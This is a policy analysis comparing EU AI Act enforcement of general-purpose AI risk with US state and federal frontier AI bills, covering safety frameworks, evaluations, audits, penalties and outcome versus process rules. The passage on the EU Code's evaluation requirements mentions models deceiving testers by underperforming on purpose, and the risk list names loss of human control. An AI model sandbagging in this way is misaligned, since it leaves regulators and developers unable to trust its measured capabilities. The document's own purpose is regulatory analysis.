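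The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which took nine months. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they describe the Code as a voluntary tool that specifies one way of complying with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security sets out the duties for systemic risk. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code and that Meta did not. Companies that do not sign can expect more requests for information.

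Signing the Code does not prove that a company complies with the law. Article 55 reserves the presumption of compliance for harmonised standards, and the Code's drafters expressly deny that following the Code is conclusive evidence of compliance. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, nevertheless describes the Code as creating that presumption.

In the Code's recitals, the drafters also call finding the best methods for making these models safe "an evolving challenge" and invoke the precautionary principle for risks that the available data do not yet allow anyone to assess fully. This supports the view that weak measurement shaped the Code. But the decision to leave detail to a secondary document is poor evidence for that view, because the EU does the same for lifts and machinery, which engineers know how to test. The difference is that a lift standard can specify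 loads and distances, while the Code has no comparable figure for a model's risk.

### From the safety framework to the release decision

A developer that signs the Code starts by writing a safety framework. The Code (Samwald et al.) requires this framework to include the developer's criteria for accepting a risk, an outline of the safeguards needed at each level of danger, and an estimate of when the developer's models will reach the next level. The framework also lists the points in development at which the developer will run quick tests, and explains whether outsiders, including governments, have any influence on a release. The developer must approve the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval, and reassess the framework at least every twelve months.

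Next, the developer identifies the model's risks. It must include four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for others, such as risks to privacy, the environment or critical infrastructure. For each risk it identifies, the developer writes scenarios for how the harm might happen.

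The developer then evaluates the model against those scenarios. The Code's requirements for this step are demanding and address several weaknesses of current evaluations by name. Testers must try to bring out the model's full ability at least as well as the misusers in the scenario could. They must use methods that reduce the chance of the model deceiving them, for example by underperforming on purpose. They need enough computing power to repeat runs and, where appropriate, access to a version with the fewest safeguards. They also need adequate time, and the Code gives the example of at least 20 business days for most risks and methods.

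The developer uses the results and other evidence to estimate how probable and how severe the harm would be. The Code allows it to express this estimate as a probability distribution or as a single word such as "moderate" or "critical". This freedom is realistic, since a precise probability of a biological attack would often be spurious, but it also allows two developers to comply fully and submit estimates that can't be put on the same scale.

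The developer then decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead, and if necessary withhold, restrict or withdraw the model. Once it decides to release the model, it sends the AI Office a report with a detailed justification for that decision, the conditions under which the justification would fail, and all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks. The report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more. An official who reads the samples may notice a faulty grader or a misunderstood task that an average score would hide.

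The report is due by the time of release but does not need the Office's approval. A developer acting in good faith may deliver the full version up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim one. The developer must update the report when something materially undermines the report's justification, and at least every six months for its most capable models unless an exception applies. If a model is involved in a serious incident, the deadline for the first incident report depends on the harm: 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious damage to health, property or the environment.

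### Who decides what is "acceptable"

The Code's outcome test applies at the release decision. A developer may proceed only if the systemic risks "are determined to be acceptable", and the developer makes that determination itself, using criteria it wrote.

Samwald and colleagues limit how a developer may write its own criteria for acceptable risk. For the four compulsory risks, the developer must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, with at least one tier above the model's present level. It must also justify why staying within its criteria keeps the risk acceptable, and add a safety margin in case tests missed an ability or somebody gets around the safeguards.

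These conditions require measurable capabilities, which evaluations can partly establish, but leave developers to argue how much risk those capabilities create. Suppose a tier is defined as "can guide a novice through most steps of producing a known pathogen". A good trial could show that a model has reached this tier, but a trial in which the model falls short would be weaker evidence that it has not. A developer can still sell a model that reaches the tier if it concludes that the model's safeguards reduce the risk enough. That decision depends on whether the safeguards will hold, which red-teaming cannot prove.

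CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes the best case that this is more than paperwork. Developers choose how much risk they will tolerate, but they must do so in advance and in measurable terms, so they cannot loosen the limit when a profitable release is at stake. The obligation to stop is also binding, because a signatory has to follow its plan, unlike firms under the Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals. If it releases a model in breach of its own criteria, it has broken its commitment, and the AI Office holds the document that shows this.

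CSET is right about the record but overstates how firmly the Code binds a developer. The Code lets developers update their frameworks and does not expressly forbid moving a tier upwards. Developers must keep the framework state-of-the-art, explain each change in a log and send the new version to the Office. A developer could therefore relax a limit before a launch, but it could not do so secretly and would have to defend the new limit to a regulator.

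Martino Lena raises a different objection, that developers present value judgements as technical findings. When OpenAI tested what its GPT-6 Astra model could do, the model sometimes refused dangerous tasks, which left it unclear whether the model could have done them. OpenAI counted these refusals as successes and disclosed that it had. This choice is cautious because it risks overstating the danger rather than missing it, but another developer could count refusals as failures and report a lower score. Martino Lena proposes that the Office publish a list of the points where such choices arise and require every developer to explain its choice at each.

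The proposal would make reports easier to compare, though better testing could remove part of this problem. Evaluators could measure more directly what a model can do by testing a version trained without refusals, and the Code already calls for developers to give them such a version where one exists. But no test could determine how much danger is acceptable.

### Outside evaluators and the two exceptions

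Because developers have an interest in how their own models are rated, the Code requires independent external evaluators, as well as the developer's own staff, to test the model for systemic risk. These evaluators must be independent of the company in finances, operations and management, and the company must give them adequate access, information and time. They can advise the company but cannot veto a release.

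A developer may do without them if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm, and must know of nothing else that would materially raise the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The reference can be a model that has been through the Code's full process, or one that was on sale before the Code appeared in July 2025, as long as there is no reasonable ground to think its risks unacceptable. An older model can therefore serve as a reference without having had a full assessment. This exemption matters little at the frontier, where a new model will usually outscore the old ones, but it matters more for smaller releases.

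The other exception applies if the developer looks for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. It must start looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could matter more because, according to Christoph, very few people are qualified to assess frontier models. The developer also decides, within the Code's criteria, who counts as qualified. It must explain in the model report why it went without outside evaluators, so the Office can at least ask whether the search was genuine.

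### What the AI Office can verify about biological risk

Biological misuse, for example, is one of the risks that developers must cover. The AI Office can use the framework and the model report to check whether the developer defined tiers for this risk, ran tests, described how it brought out the model's abilities, employed outside evaluators and explained its decision. A missing or late document is a clear breach.

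Judging the content is harder. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published by the research organisation GovAI in October 2026, identifies three obstacles. One is that developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. The choice of baseline alone can change a result substantially. Suppose 10% of novices complete a laboratory task with the internet alone, 25% with last year's model and 30% with the new one. A developer that compares the new model with the internet reports a gain of 20 percentage points, while one that compares it with last year's model reports a gain of 5. Both figures are correct, but a regulator who saw them in reports from two companies could conclude that one model was four times as helpful as the other.

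Another obstacle is that evaluations have concentrated on the public version of a model. Some developers also run trusted-access programmes, which give vetted users, such as biologists, abilities that the developer withholds from the public. The risk then depends on how well the developer vets those users and secures their accounts, and testing the public version does not measure either.

The Office also has limited information about what happens when a developer discovers a biological risk, before or after release. The Code requires monitoring after release but lists the methods only as examples. Its incident deadlines apply once harm has occurred or the developer suspects it. A broken filter that nobody has yet exploited may count only as a near miss, in which case the developer must update its report "within a reasonable amount of time" if the discovery undermines its safety case. The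 Office has nothing to examine until the developer notices the fault, and the gap in Anthropic's classifier lasted eleven months.

GovAI makes nine recommendations. The priorities include reporting biological uplift in a standard format, testing trusted-access versions, reporting how safeguards perform under attack, and setting up procedures for monitoring and escalation. GovAI also wants each capability threshold tied to a named response. A framework currently needs only a high-level description of the safeguards for each tier, so if a developer promises "stronger protections", an inspector cannot tell whether it kept the promise.

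Most of these changes would help the Office compare developers, which current evaluations can support, without anyone having to set an acceptable probability of an attack. But GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (June 2026) finds no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or how they compare between models, so a standard form for reporting their performance would still need a standard test.

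The Office is trying to obtain its own tests, which would let it test every model in the same way and rely less on what each developer chooses to report. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that the Office had chosen it to develop evaluations of biological threats, as part of a consortium led by FAR.AI. GovAI belongs to the same consortium, so it has a stake in the Office's demand for such work, although its criticisms are easy to check against the Code.

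### The powers in force since August 2026

The duties for frontier models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

*Article 91* of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to demand the documents that developers must keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Under *Article 92*, the AI Office may run its own evaluation of a model to assess compliance when those documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after a warning from the Act's panel of scientific experts. It can appoint independent experts and require access to the model, including its source code.

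The Commission can then request corrective measures under Article 93. It may request that a developer mitigate a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. It may also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model where this is necessary and appropriate. Oddly, the article's power to request compliance covers the duties in Articles 53 and 54, which apply to all general-purpose models, but not the systemic-risk duties in Article 55. To enforce those, the Commission would have to use its other powers or impose a fine.

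Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing a request for information is itself an offence.

These powers let the Office judge results, but mainly to identify danger rather than to confirm safety. Evaluators can establish a "serious and substantiated concern" by recording a model's success at a dangerous task or a repeatable attack on a safeguard. The Commission does not have to prove that the model will cause a catastrophe. Developers can also sell a model without first obtaining a certificate. In this respect the Act suits current evaluation science better than an advance risk limit would.

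The Office's powers are weaker against a model that merely might be dangerous. If a developer's tests found little and its report is complete, the Office would have to produce contrary evidence or show that the developer's criteria were badly justified. The law sets no threshold for the Office to cite, and the developer could contest its reading of ambiguous results. A missing report is much easier to punish, which creates a temptation to enforce the paperwork first. Christoph warns that the system could produce documents that satisfy the law without providing useful information about safety.

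Staffing will influence which way this goes. Christoph describes the unit for systemic-risk models as small, and cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the EU employ at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Office can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and has opened a channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An employee who reports a suppressed test result could help the Office more than many pages of model reports.

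Official guidance has so far been most concrete about how companies organise themselves. In October the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which includes a detailed checklist for assigning oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance of risk within a company. An inspector can verify these assignments from meeting minutes and job descriptions. Assigning responsibility may well improve decisions, but it does not settle how much risk those responsible may accept.

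### How much testing the Office may demand

EU law's principle of proportionality also limits how much the regulator can ask for. A measure must be suitable for its aim, no more restrictive than an equally effective alternative, and not clearly more burdensome than its benefit justifies. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply this principle to testing frontier models in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. Several of them work at the AI Office but write in a personal capacity.

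They regard an evaluation as suitable if it is realistic, sensitive enough to detect changes in ability, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous. They consider it necessary only if no less burdensome evaluation would give the regulator as much information. The burden includes money, computing power, staff time and intrusion into the company's systems. For the final balancing step, they suggest starting with tests that impose little burden and moving to more burdensome ones if the results are unclear or worrying.

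They illustrate this with three tests of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. HonestCyberEval takes few resources because it shows the model the code that contains the flaw. A model that fails even with this help would probably fail in reality, but success is only weak evidence that it could manage without the help. BountyBench is closer to how professionals work and takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers more flaws, of more kinds, under highly realistic conditions, and appears to take the most resources. A regulator could require HonestCyberEval from every developer and the other two only from those whose models pass it.

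The approach is sensible, and it addresses the complaint that the EU would require too much testing. It will save less work with the strongest models, though, because they already pass hard hacking tests, so a simple test would rarely rule out the need for more. The simple test is also reliable only if the model performs as well as it can.

Mougan and colleagues concede that nobody yet has a settled method for deciding when a required evaluation is proportionate. Researchers cannot reduce the value of a test's information to one number, so somebody has to judge whether a small gain in information is worth a large cost. A regulator can require a test without predicting the model's risk, but it needs to know how informative the test is to defend that requirement. Immature evaluation science therefore makes process rules harder to enforce, though it causes more difficulty for outcome standards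 such as risk limits.

### "Appropriate" accuracy for high-risk systems

The Act treats AI systems differently from the models inside them. It classes a system as high-risk if the system serves certain sensitive purposes, for example in education or law enforcement, or is part of a product that already needs outside safety checks, such as a medical device. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", which is an outcome standard but doesn't specify a number.

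Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues use software that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, to explain why it is hard to set a numerical standard for accuracy. One app claims 99.8% accuracy. Because melanoma is rare, a program that always answers "no melanoma" could score about as well across the whole population while finding no cancer.

In an invented example, 100,000 people use a detector and 200 of them have melanoma. Of the two systems below, the cautious one finds 90% of the melanomas and raises a false alarm for 5% of healthy people, while the selective one finds 70% and raises a false alarm for 1%. F1 is a common score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of melanomas found with the share of alarms that are correct.

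| System | Melanomas found | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no" | 0 of 200 | 0 | 99.8% | 0 |
| Cautious | 180 of 200 | 4,990 | 95.0% | 0.07 |
| Selective | 140 of 200 | 998 | 98.9% | 0.21 |

The useless program has the highest accuracy, the selective system has the highest F1 score, and the cautious system finds the most melanomas. A legal minimum of 98% accuracy would ban the cautious system but allow the useless program, which finds no melanomas.

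Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues discuss weighting the errors by a factor *U*, which expresses how much worse a missed melanoma is than a false alarm. The total cost is then the number of false alarms plus *U* times the number of missed cancers. The cautious system misses 20 and the selective one misses 60, so the cautious one is better when

4,990 + 20*U* < 998 + 60*U*

which means when *U* is greater than about 100. No experiment can determine whether missing a cancer is 100 times as bad as sending a healthy person to a dermatologist. Some people would also reject the calculation itself, because it trades a patient's life against the efficiency of a health service.

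Melanoma can look different in different populations, so a good average on the test data may hide failures in one group. A developer can balance the data by sex, ethnicity, age or diagnosis, but balancing all of them at once requires a very large collection of images. If only five melanomas in the test set come from older Black women and the system finds four, the measured detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 28% to 99%.

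The melanoma case suggests that immature measurement alone does not explain why the Act lacks numbers. Testers have labelled images and can count the errors, and their methods are far more settled than those for judging whether a frontier model could help with a weapon. The Act cannot set a single figure because one article covers many different uses and because choosing a figure requires a value judgement about errors. Once somebody had made that judgement, the EU could still set a minimum detection rate for melanoma software alone, as it sets a limit on nitrogen oxides for diesel cars.

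### The technical standards and their deadlines

The Act leaves the meaning of "appropriate" largely to harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing. One draft, prEN 18229-2, covers accuracy and robustness. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to explain how to choose, measure and document accuracy metrics but not to set acceptable levels, because standards bodies usually avoid hard value questions and experts do not agree on thresholds across so many fields. If they are right, the standard will in practice turn a loose outcome requirement into something close to a process rule.

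The standards were due by August 2025, but Smith reported that they would slip into 2026. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work, including skipping the final formal vote on a draft if the earlier consultation went well. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that follow a finished standard benefit from a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has checked the standard against the Act and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

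CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, a standard on quality management, in July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers how a company organises its work on high-risk systems, so it does not set an accuracy level or replace the Code for frontier models. A fact sheet from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, still lists the standards on risk management and trustworthiness as under development.

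The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, partly so that standards and guidelines would be ready first, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027 respectively.

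The Commission had proposed linking the deadlines to the readiness of the standards, but legislators chose fixed dates. Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* points out that the duties will now apply whether or not the standards exist. The maker of a melanoma detector that counts as a medical device must therefore reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy by August 2028, even if it has to work out that level itself.

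## What happened to outcome standards in US frontier AI bills?

Two US state legislatures have passed bills banning the release of frontier models that pose an unreasonable risk. California's governor vetoed that state's bill in 2024. New York's governor signed the other, but the state removed the ban about three months later, in March 2026. The current frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois consist of process rules. A bill in Congress would bring back a form of outcome standard, but it has not passed.

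### The early drafts of SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. Under its early drafts, a developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by claiming a "limited duty exemption" before it began training a model. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* shows two versions of the test for this exemption. At first, the developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one. Legislators then changed the test to require "reasonable assurance" that the model did not have such a capability and would not come close.

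Both versions required a developer to show that a model lacked an ability, and evaluations can support such a claim only provisionally. The developer would also have had to extrapolate from earlier models, because the new one would not have been finished and ready to test.

An Assembly committee removed the exemption in the summer of 2024. The amendments also introduced outside audits starting in 2028, according to the California Assembly's analysis. A later text from the California Legislature brought the first audits forward to January 2026.

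### Reasonable care and unreasonable risk

The bill the legislature passed in August 2024 mixed all three kinds of rule. A developer had to write, follow and publish a safety plan, a process rule. The developer also had to be able to shut its model down completely, a prescriptive rule. Two other clauses were outcome standards, which dealt with the risk itself.

One required the developer to take "reasonable care" to prevent its model from causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The blogger Zvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, summarises a critical harm as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from related incidents. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law. American courts sometimes explain it with a formula from a 1947 case about a drifting barge, under which a firm is negligent if it omits a precaution whose cost *B* is less than the expected loss it would prevent:

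*B* < *P* × *L*

Here *L* is the size of the loss and *P* is the amount by which the precaution reduces its probability. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and cuts the chance of a $1 billion harm from 3% to 0.5%. It prevents an expected loss of 0.025 × $1 billion, or $25 million, so leaving it out would be negligent. If it cut the chance only to 1.5%, it would prevent an expected loss of $15 million, and the firm could leave it out. A court would rarely have figures this precise, but after an accident it can at least study how the harm happened and ask which precaution would have prevented it.

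The other clause in the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, an outcome standard, prohibited a developer from releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would "cause or materially enable a critical harm". The ban also covered the developer's own use of the model, except for purposes such as training and evaluating it.

A developer could comply with one clause and violate the other with the same model. A developer that has taken every affordable precaution has met its duty of care, but the remaining risk may still be unreasonable. If skilled red-teamers kept breaking the best available safeguards and getting real help with a pathogen, even a careful developer might have had to keep the model off the market.

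The standard was loose because the bill did not set a number for "unreasonable". The state would have had to persuade a court that a particular model was too dangerous, but nobody would have had to certify that a model was safe. This difference matters because evaluations are much better at showing danger than at ruling it out. The clause could probably have worked in a flagrant case, but it would have been far less useful against a model whose test results were ambiguous.

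### Anthropic's letter and the veto

In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to California's legislators, offering to support SB 1047 if they amended it. The company argued that developers were still working out the best ways to prevent catastrophes, so it was too early for the state to dictate particular precautions and enforce them before any harm had occurred. It wanted the law to deter catastrophes instead by holding a company responsible if it caused one, with courts considering the quality of the company's safety plan when deciding how responsible it was.

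The letter asked the legislature to impose liability after harm occurred and to give up most of the enforcement that would have depended on predicting harm. Liability for harm is also an outcome standard, so the letter did not oppose outcome standards as such.

Legislators accepted part of this in August. They replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" with a duty to take reasonable care, and limited the fines. By Zvi's account, the Attorney General could fine a developer whose failure to take reasonable care caused or materially enabled a critical harm. The final text also allowed fines for violations that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The release ban stayed in the bill, but a developer that broke it without harming or imminently endangering anyone would probably not have paid a fine. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed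 its costs, though it was not certain.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected mainly that it covered models because of their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and he argued that smaller specialised models could be just as dangerous. He agreed that California should have safety protocols and enforceable consequences for bad actors.

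### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom commissioned experts to write the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025. The experts emphasised transparency and proposed that independent specialists test models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, follows the emphasis on transparency and drops the release ban and the shutdown duty. In July 2025, legislators added a duty to retain an outside evaluator, but they removed it before the final text, so a developer now only has to disclose whether it used one. The duty would still have been a process rule, because a developer could have complied by hiring an evaluator, whatever the evaluator found. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

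SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards and reviews both before a release. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* notes that neither law explicitly requires any specific test, which leaves open how much testing is enough.

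The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. These thresholds determine which risks the framework must discuss, but they do not prohibit a model that poses such a risk. The definition also excludes information that people can already find elsewhere in a substantially similar form. A developer therefore has to consider what its model adds to existing sources, as in the comparison that Guha and colleagues made with Wikipedia.

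The duty to comply with the framework gives SB 53 more force than a pure disclosure law. If a developer's framework says it will not release a model above a certain score without a certain safeguard, the Attorney General can sue it for releasing one, so the state can enforce an outcome standard that the developer set for itself. But the developer can change the framework, and has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version with a justification. It could therefore relax a limit, release the model and publish its reasons afterwards, though it would have to summarise its risk assessment at release.

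SB 53 did not adopt Anthropic's alternative either. According to Gluck, the Attorney General can seek a penalty from a large developer for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, or breaking its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Causing a catastrophe is not itself a ground for a penalty, so a developer that caused one while following an adequate-looking framework could owe the state nothing under this law. Victims could still sue under ordinary negligence law.

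### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, the stricter of the two states' bills that year. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the Act barred large developers from releasing any frontier model that would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". A critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, resulting from certain kinds of model behaviour. The Act also required developers to have an independent audit every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report.

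Governor Kathy Hochul signed this text in December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to amend it. New York governors often negotiate such changes, called chapter amendments, in exchange for signing a bill. Accounts of the Act therefore differ. CSIS describes the audit as missing from the signed text, and Gluck treats the amendments as part of what Hochul signed in December. The amended version, which became law on 27 March 2026, contains neither the release ban nor the audit.

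The amendment also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. It removed the Act's own protections for whistleblowers. But it lowered the threshold for harm from 100 people to more than 50, and dropped the requirement that the harm be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. The amended Act therefore covers a wider range of risks than the original, but requires developers to do less about them.

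New York kept some provisions that California lacks. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will oversee the Act and can write rules to implement it, including further reporting or publication requirements. The office could use this power to demand much more detail about evaluations, but it probably could not restore the release ban, which legislators deliberately removed.

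The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Illinois and the annual audit

Illinois restored the audit but not the ban in SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it in July 2026. LegiScan lists the Act's effective date as 1 January 2027. The audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

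Each year, a large developer must hire an independent auditor with suitable expertise and none of the specified conflicts of interest. Cooley says the auditor must judge whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act. The auditor must also, by Cooley's account, assess the developer's internal controls and governance, identify material departures from the Act's requirements and recommend improvements where appropriate. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report, and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General.

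The auditor does not have to decide whether the model is safe or its risk acceptable. Suppose a developer's framework requires it to test whether a new model gives help with biological weapons, have a senior committee review the results and record the committee's reasons. The auditor can use files and interviews to confirm that all of this happened. The developer may still have substantially complied even if the committee read a worrying result too optimistically.

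Cooley calls the Act a move from transparency to verification, and suggests that AI audits will involve judgements about model safety and whether safeguards work. The Act does require verification, since a company can no longer simply declare that it follows its own plan. But whether an audit tests how well safeguards work will depend largely on what the developer has promised in its framework. An auditor can check a promise to block 99% of a defined set of dangerous requests by running the set and counting how many are blocked. If the developer promises only "appropriate safeguards", the auditor can do little more than confirm that some exist. This gives companies a reason to write vague promises, although the public and the Attorney General will be able to see how vague they are.

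Cooley also warns clients that audit findings could become evidence in investigations and lawsuits. This could be one of the audit's more important effects, because a victim who sues after an accident would have an independent record of the weaknesses the company knew about.

### The three laws compared

The table lists the main duties of the three laws. Most of these duties apply only to large developers, which all three laws define as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

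| Duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Process rule |
| Publish a report on each new frontier model by the time of release | Yes | Yes | Yes | Process rule |
| Send the state summaries of the risks from internal use of models, normally every three months | Yes | Yes | Yes | Process rule |
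| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Process rule |
| Report incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Process rule |
| File a statement identifying the company, and pay fees | No | Yes | Yes | Process rule |
| Protect whistleblowers and give them an internal channel | Yes | No; removed in 2026 | Yes | Process rule |
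| Undergo an independent audit every year | No; evaluator duty removed in 2025 | No; removed in 2026 | Yes, from 2028 | Process rule |
| Withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk | No | No; removed in 2026 | No | Outcome standard |

Other states are considering similar bills. CSIS reports that Michigan's bill would require outside audits but is not close to passing, while the Massachusetts bill would only make developers disclose whether they used an outside evaluator.

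*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the think tank AEI, which generally favours light regulation, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. This is a good argument against telling developers which filter to install, but a weaker one against an outcome standard, which need not change whenever the technology does. In Coglianese and Lazer's scheme, rapid change justifies relying on process rules only if the results are also hard to measure.

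### The federal order of June 2026

The federal government came close to requiring proof of safety in spring 2026. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. CSIS recounts that Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, then described a possible executive order under which the public would get such models only after they had been "proven safe". Such an order would have created an outcome standard that models had to meet before release, and someone would have had to decide what counted as proof.

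President Trump signed a much weaker order on 2 June. Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development* (2026) gives its title as "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". The order lets companies voluntarily submit their models for government review before release. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) adds that much of it concerns defending the government's own computer systems, and that it creates a clearinghouse through which agencies and companies can coordinate cybersecurity work. A company that declines a review breaks no rule, and nothing in the arrangement CSIS describes makes release depend on the result.

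Around the same time, CAISI, which already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. The government will therefore see more test results, but it has no standard for judging them.

Ten days after the order, the government used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. According to CSIS, the restriction blocked people who were not US citizens from using them. A government with other legal powers can evidently restrict a model without first defining an acceptable level of risk.

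### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes duties much like those in state laws, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. The draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that it would turn the states' minimum standards into a federal maximum.

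Unlike the state laws, the draft defined "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists this definition along with a new kind of body, the independent verification organisation. Both reappeared in the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

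The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering how probable and how large each is. This is an outcome standard. In the simplest reading, a model passes if

*benefit* > *probability of catastrophe* × *loss*

If a model has expected benefits of $50 billion and could cause a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, the expected benefits and losses are equal when the probability of catastrophe is 0.5%. A verifier who puts the probability at 0.1% would expect a loss of $10 billion and pass the model, whereas one who puts it at 1% would expect a loss of $100 billion and fail it. Verifiers cannot tell these two probabilities apart with current evaluations. The standard also allows a very useful model to be more dangerous than a less useful one, which is a value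 judgement that some people would reject.

The bill would apply this standard mainly through the verifiers:

1. An organisation that wants to be a verifier submits a plan describing its benchmarks, metrics and methods to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Under Secretary may grant a licence only after finding every element of the plan adequate to ensure that the models it assesses achieve acceptable mitigation.
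2. Each very large developer, meaning one with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, hires a licensed verifier and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems.
3. The verifier reports to the developer and the Under Secretary at least every six months, naming any weakness and recommending corrections.
4. The developer has 14 days to explain what it has done or will do about them. Within another seven days, the verifier gives its opinion on whether that is enough.

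The consequences for a developer that fails to reach acceptable mitigation are less clear. The bill would fine a very large developer up to $1 million per violation per day for failing to hire a verifier, give it access, answer its report or publish the findings, or for misleading the government about them. Failing to reach acceptable mitigation is not on the list of violations, so a developer could apparently receive a report that its safeguards are inadequate, reply on time that it disagrees, and owe no fine. The Under Secretary could close some of this gap through the regulations the bill calls for on when corrective action is mandatory.

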